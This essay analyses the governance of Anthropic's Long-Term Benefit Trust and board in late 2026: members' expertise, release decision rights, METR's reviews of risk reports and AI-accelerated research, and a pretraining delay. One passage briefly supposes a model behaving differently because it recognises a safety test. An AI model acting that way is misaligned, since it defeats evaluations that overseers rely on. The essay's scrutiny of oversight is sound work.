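The table lists the trustees as of late October 2026 and the directors as of 7 October. The trust also had one vacancy.

| Person | Seat | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Trustee (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain |
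| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Economist; former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Harvard astrophysicist; member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government |
| Reed Hastings | Director, elected by the trust | Co-founder of Netflix; trained as a computer scientist |
| Chris Liddell | Director, elected by the trust | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; former White House official |
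| Vas Narasimhan | Director, elected by the trust | Physician; chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
| Dario Amodei | Director, elected by common shareholders | AI researcher; co-founder and chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Director (chair), elected by common shareholders | Co-founder and president |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director, elected by investors | Venture capitalist |

Dario Amodei is probably the only person on the list who could fully judge the raw results of a model's safety tests without help. Among the people who don't work for Anthropic, Stubbs comes closest. According to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), he uses AI tools in his research every day and has written about how to keep research reproducible when a model can give different answers to the same question. He also helped show that the universe's expansion is accelerating,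 a result that depended on finding a faint trend in noisy measurements. He could probably tell whether a test had enough trials to support its conclusion, but he might not know whether the model had behaved differently because it recognised the test.

Others could judge particular kinds of evidence. Narasimhan knows how drug companies test for rare harms and would follow a discussion of biological weapons better than most of his colleagues. Bernanke could check a statistical estimate of how much AI is speeding up research, though Anthropic (2026) emphasised his knowledge of economies and financial crises when announcing his appointment.

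The prospectus describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover all of these except AI safety. Christiano brought that expertise in 2023, but no current trustee has a comparable background. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

### Who decides on a release

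The trustees have no known power to block a model's release. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" and the trust to concentrate on long-range issues, such as making sure the company's leaders had good reason to test future models carefully instead of racing to be first to market. The trust can do this by choosing careful directors and removing careless ones, which may work over several years but is a poor way to influence a release planned for next week.

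It is also unclear whether the directors have the final say. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's arrangements to leave such decisions to the board.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. If they decided to deploy it, they first had to send the board and the trust their decision, the report on the model's abilities and any expert feedback, but they didn't need either body's approval. The board had to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the trust. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so these steps may have changed.

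A right to see the decision beforehand is much more useful to a technical member than to a lay one. Stubbs might read such a report, notice a missing comparison and call a director that evening. A trustee who needed someone to explain the report would probably have to ask the people who wrote it, and the model might already be public by the time she understood the problem.

The trust's share also entitles it to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. A merger would presumably require notice, but a model release might not, because releasing models is Anthropic's ordinary business. Kahn reports that the trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks. It is not public how often the leaders ask for this advice, which documents the trustees receive, or whether anyone has to respond to the trustees in writing.

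### METR's reviews of the August risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One danger they cover is that AI could speed up AI research, so that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports.

In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two"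 would have been more informative than "less than two".

A lay director who had both versions could have seen the difference between those two phrases without understanding neural networks, and could have asked why the doubt was missing from the public one.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have contributed to the decision to announce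 this, but a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such information.

On the same day as the review, METR published a broader study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

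When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Bernanke or Stubbs could follow the statistics up to this point, but choosing between these explanations requires knowing how AI companies train models and prepare them for tests. The executives have that knowledge, and the trustees mostly lack it.

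The public cannot check much of this itself. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely.

The board and the trust have no publicly documented role in any of this. Directors may have read the private report and approved the wording of the public one, or they may have learned from METR that the two differed. There is also no public record of whether directors agreed to the redactions. It would matter a good deal whether a director with no stake in the company's secrecy had agreed to them.

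### The delay in training the next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He wanted the time for work on security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay and smaller-scale research would continue.

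This was more than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, when he concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. But the benefit may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A trustee who heard only that the company had given up six weeks could easily assume that dangerous capabilities would arrive six weeks later.

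There also appears to be no public record of what part, if any, the board or the trust played in this decision. The directors very likely heard about the delay, since it affected the main product of a company that had been listed for eleven days. They may have proposed it, approved it or simply been informed. The chief executive presented the delay as the company's own choice, so the episode is evidence of his caution but little evidence of whether anyone could have imposed the delay on him.

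### Outside review as a substitute for a technical trustee

METR can spend far more time on an assessment than a part-time trustee could. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the November assessment for eleven weeks. A trustee who gave Anthropic one day a week would need more than two and a half years to put in the same hours. METR can also send people with a wider range of specialities than a single technical trustee has.

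The value of the substitute depends partly on who chooses it, and in this case Anthropic does. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's criteria, which include expertise in how tests of advanced models go wrong and independence from the company, which rules out owning its shares. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But METR cannot do such work without an invitation, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited again has a reason to soften its criticism.

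In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The company had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the claim because of other evidence that had appeared since. A careful lay trustee who had the survey could have found the miscounted answer, but would have been less likely to notice METR's more important objection, that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it could do all of it.

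METR's access has also improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the August report, relied entirely on the company's internal version of that report. This is close to depending on a single source, however expert the reviewers are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace for the November assessment. They interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data on performance, computing power and staffing. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they still did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

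Anthropic keeps some control over what METR may publish. It could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In November Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what they are missing, unlike SVB's directors.

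Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that competitors could use the information. That is a reason to keep it from the public, but not from the trustees, who can promise confidentiality and have no financial stake in Anthropic or its competitors. If METR presented its full findings to the trustees in person and an Anthropic executive responded, the trustees would have the same advantage as lay judges who hear two opposing advisers with access to the same text. It is not public whether the trustees have had such a meeting.

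Even then, METR would have no vote. It can't elect a director or delay a release, and nobody has to act on a finding if the trustees don't understand why it matters. The trust could reduce its dependence on management by choosing the reviewer itself and setting some of the questions, which would take more time than expertise.

### The case for generalists and the case against

The best argument for generalist trustees is that their main job is to choose people. They need to judge whether a board candidate will ask awkward questions and keep asking when the chief executive is impatient. Shah and Bernanke have spent years running institutions and have probably seen many people fail to do this. OpenAI's crisis in 2023 was also more about the chief executive's honesty than about any technical question.

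Generalists may also find it easier to stay independent, since few have ties to developers like those that led to Christiano's recusal in Washington. Bernanke's career, for example, does not depend on what anyone at Anthropic thinks of him.

But generalists can develop ties too. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper as a trustee. Still, a trustee who might want such a job has a reason not to annoy the executives who could offer it, even if she owns no shares. Making former trustees wait two years before joining the company would remove most of that incentive. Stubbs has a much weaker tie. As an adviser at Harvard, he helped colleagues get access to several companies' AI models, including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's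 *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees have elected their own successors since. Frazier called relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either protect the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

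The case against an all-generalist trust is that the trustees have to judge not only a candidate's character but also whether she understands AI safety or merely sounds as if she does. Suppose that half of the plausible candidates are real experts, and that after interviews the trustees approve 80% of the experts and 40% of the others. A candidate they approve then has a 67% chance of being an expert. If they also ask an outside specialist, who independently approves 90% of the experts and 10% of the others, a candidate approved by both has a 95% chance. So generalists can choose well with help, provided the help doesn't come from the executives whom the new director will oversee.

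The trust could start by filling its vacancies. If its fourth seat on the board is still empty, an AI safety researcher appointed to it would see the board's papers and could question Amodei about them as a fellow director. An AI safety researcher appointed as the fifth trustee would have less influence on the next release, but she could help the other trustees choose directors for years to come. Either position would be hard to fill because the person would need to understand advanced models without having a stake in a company that builds them. If the trust can find only one such person, she would be more useful on the board.
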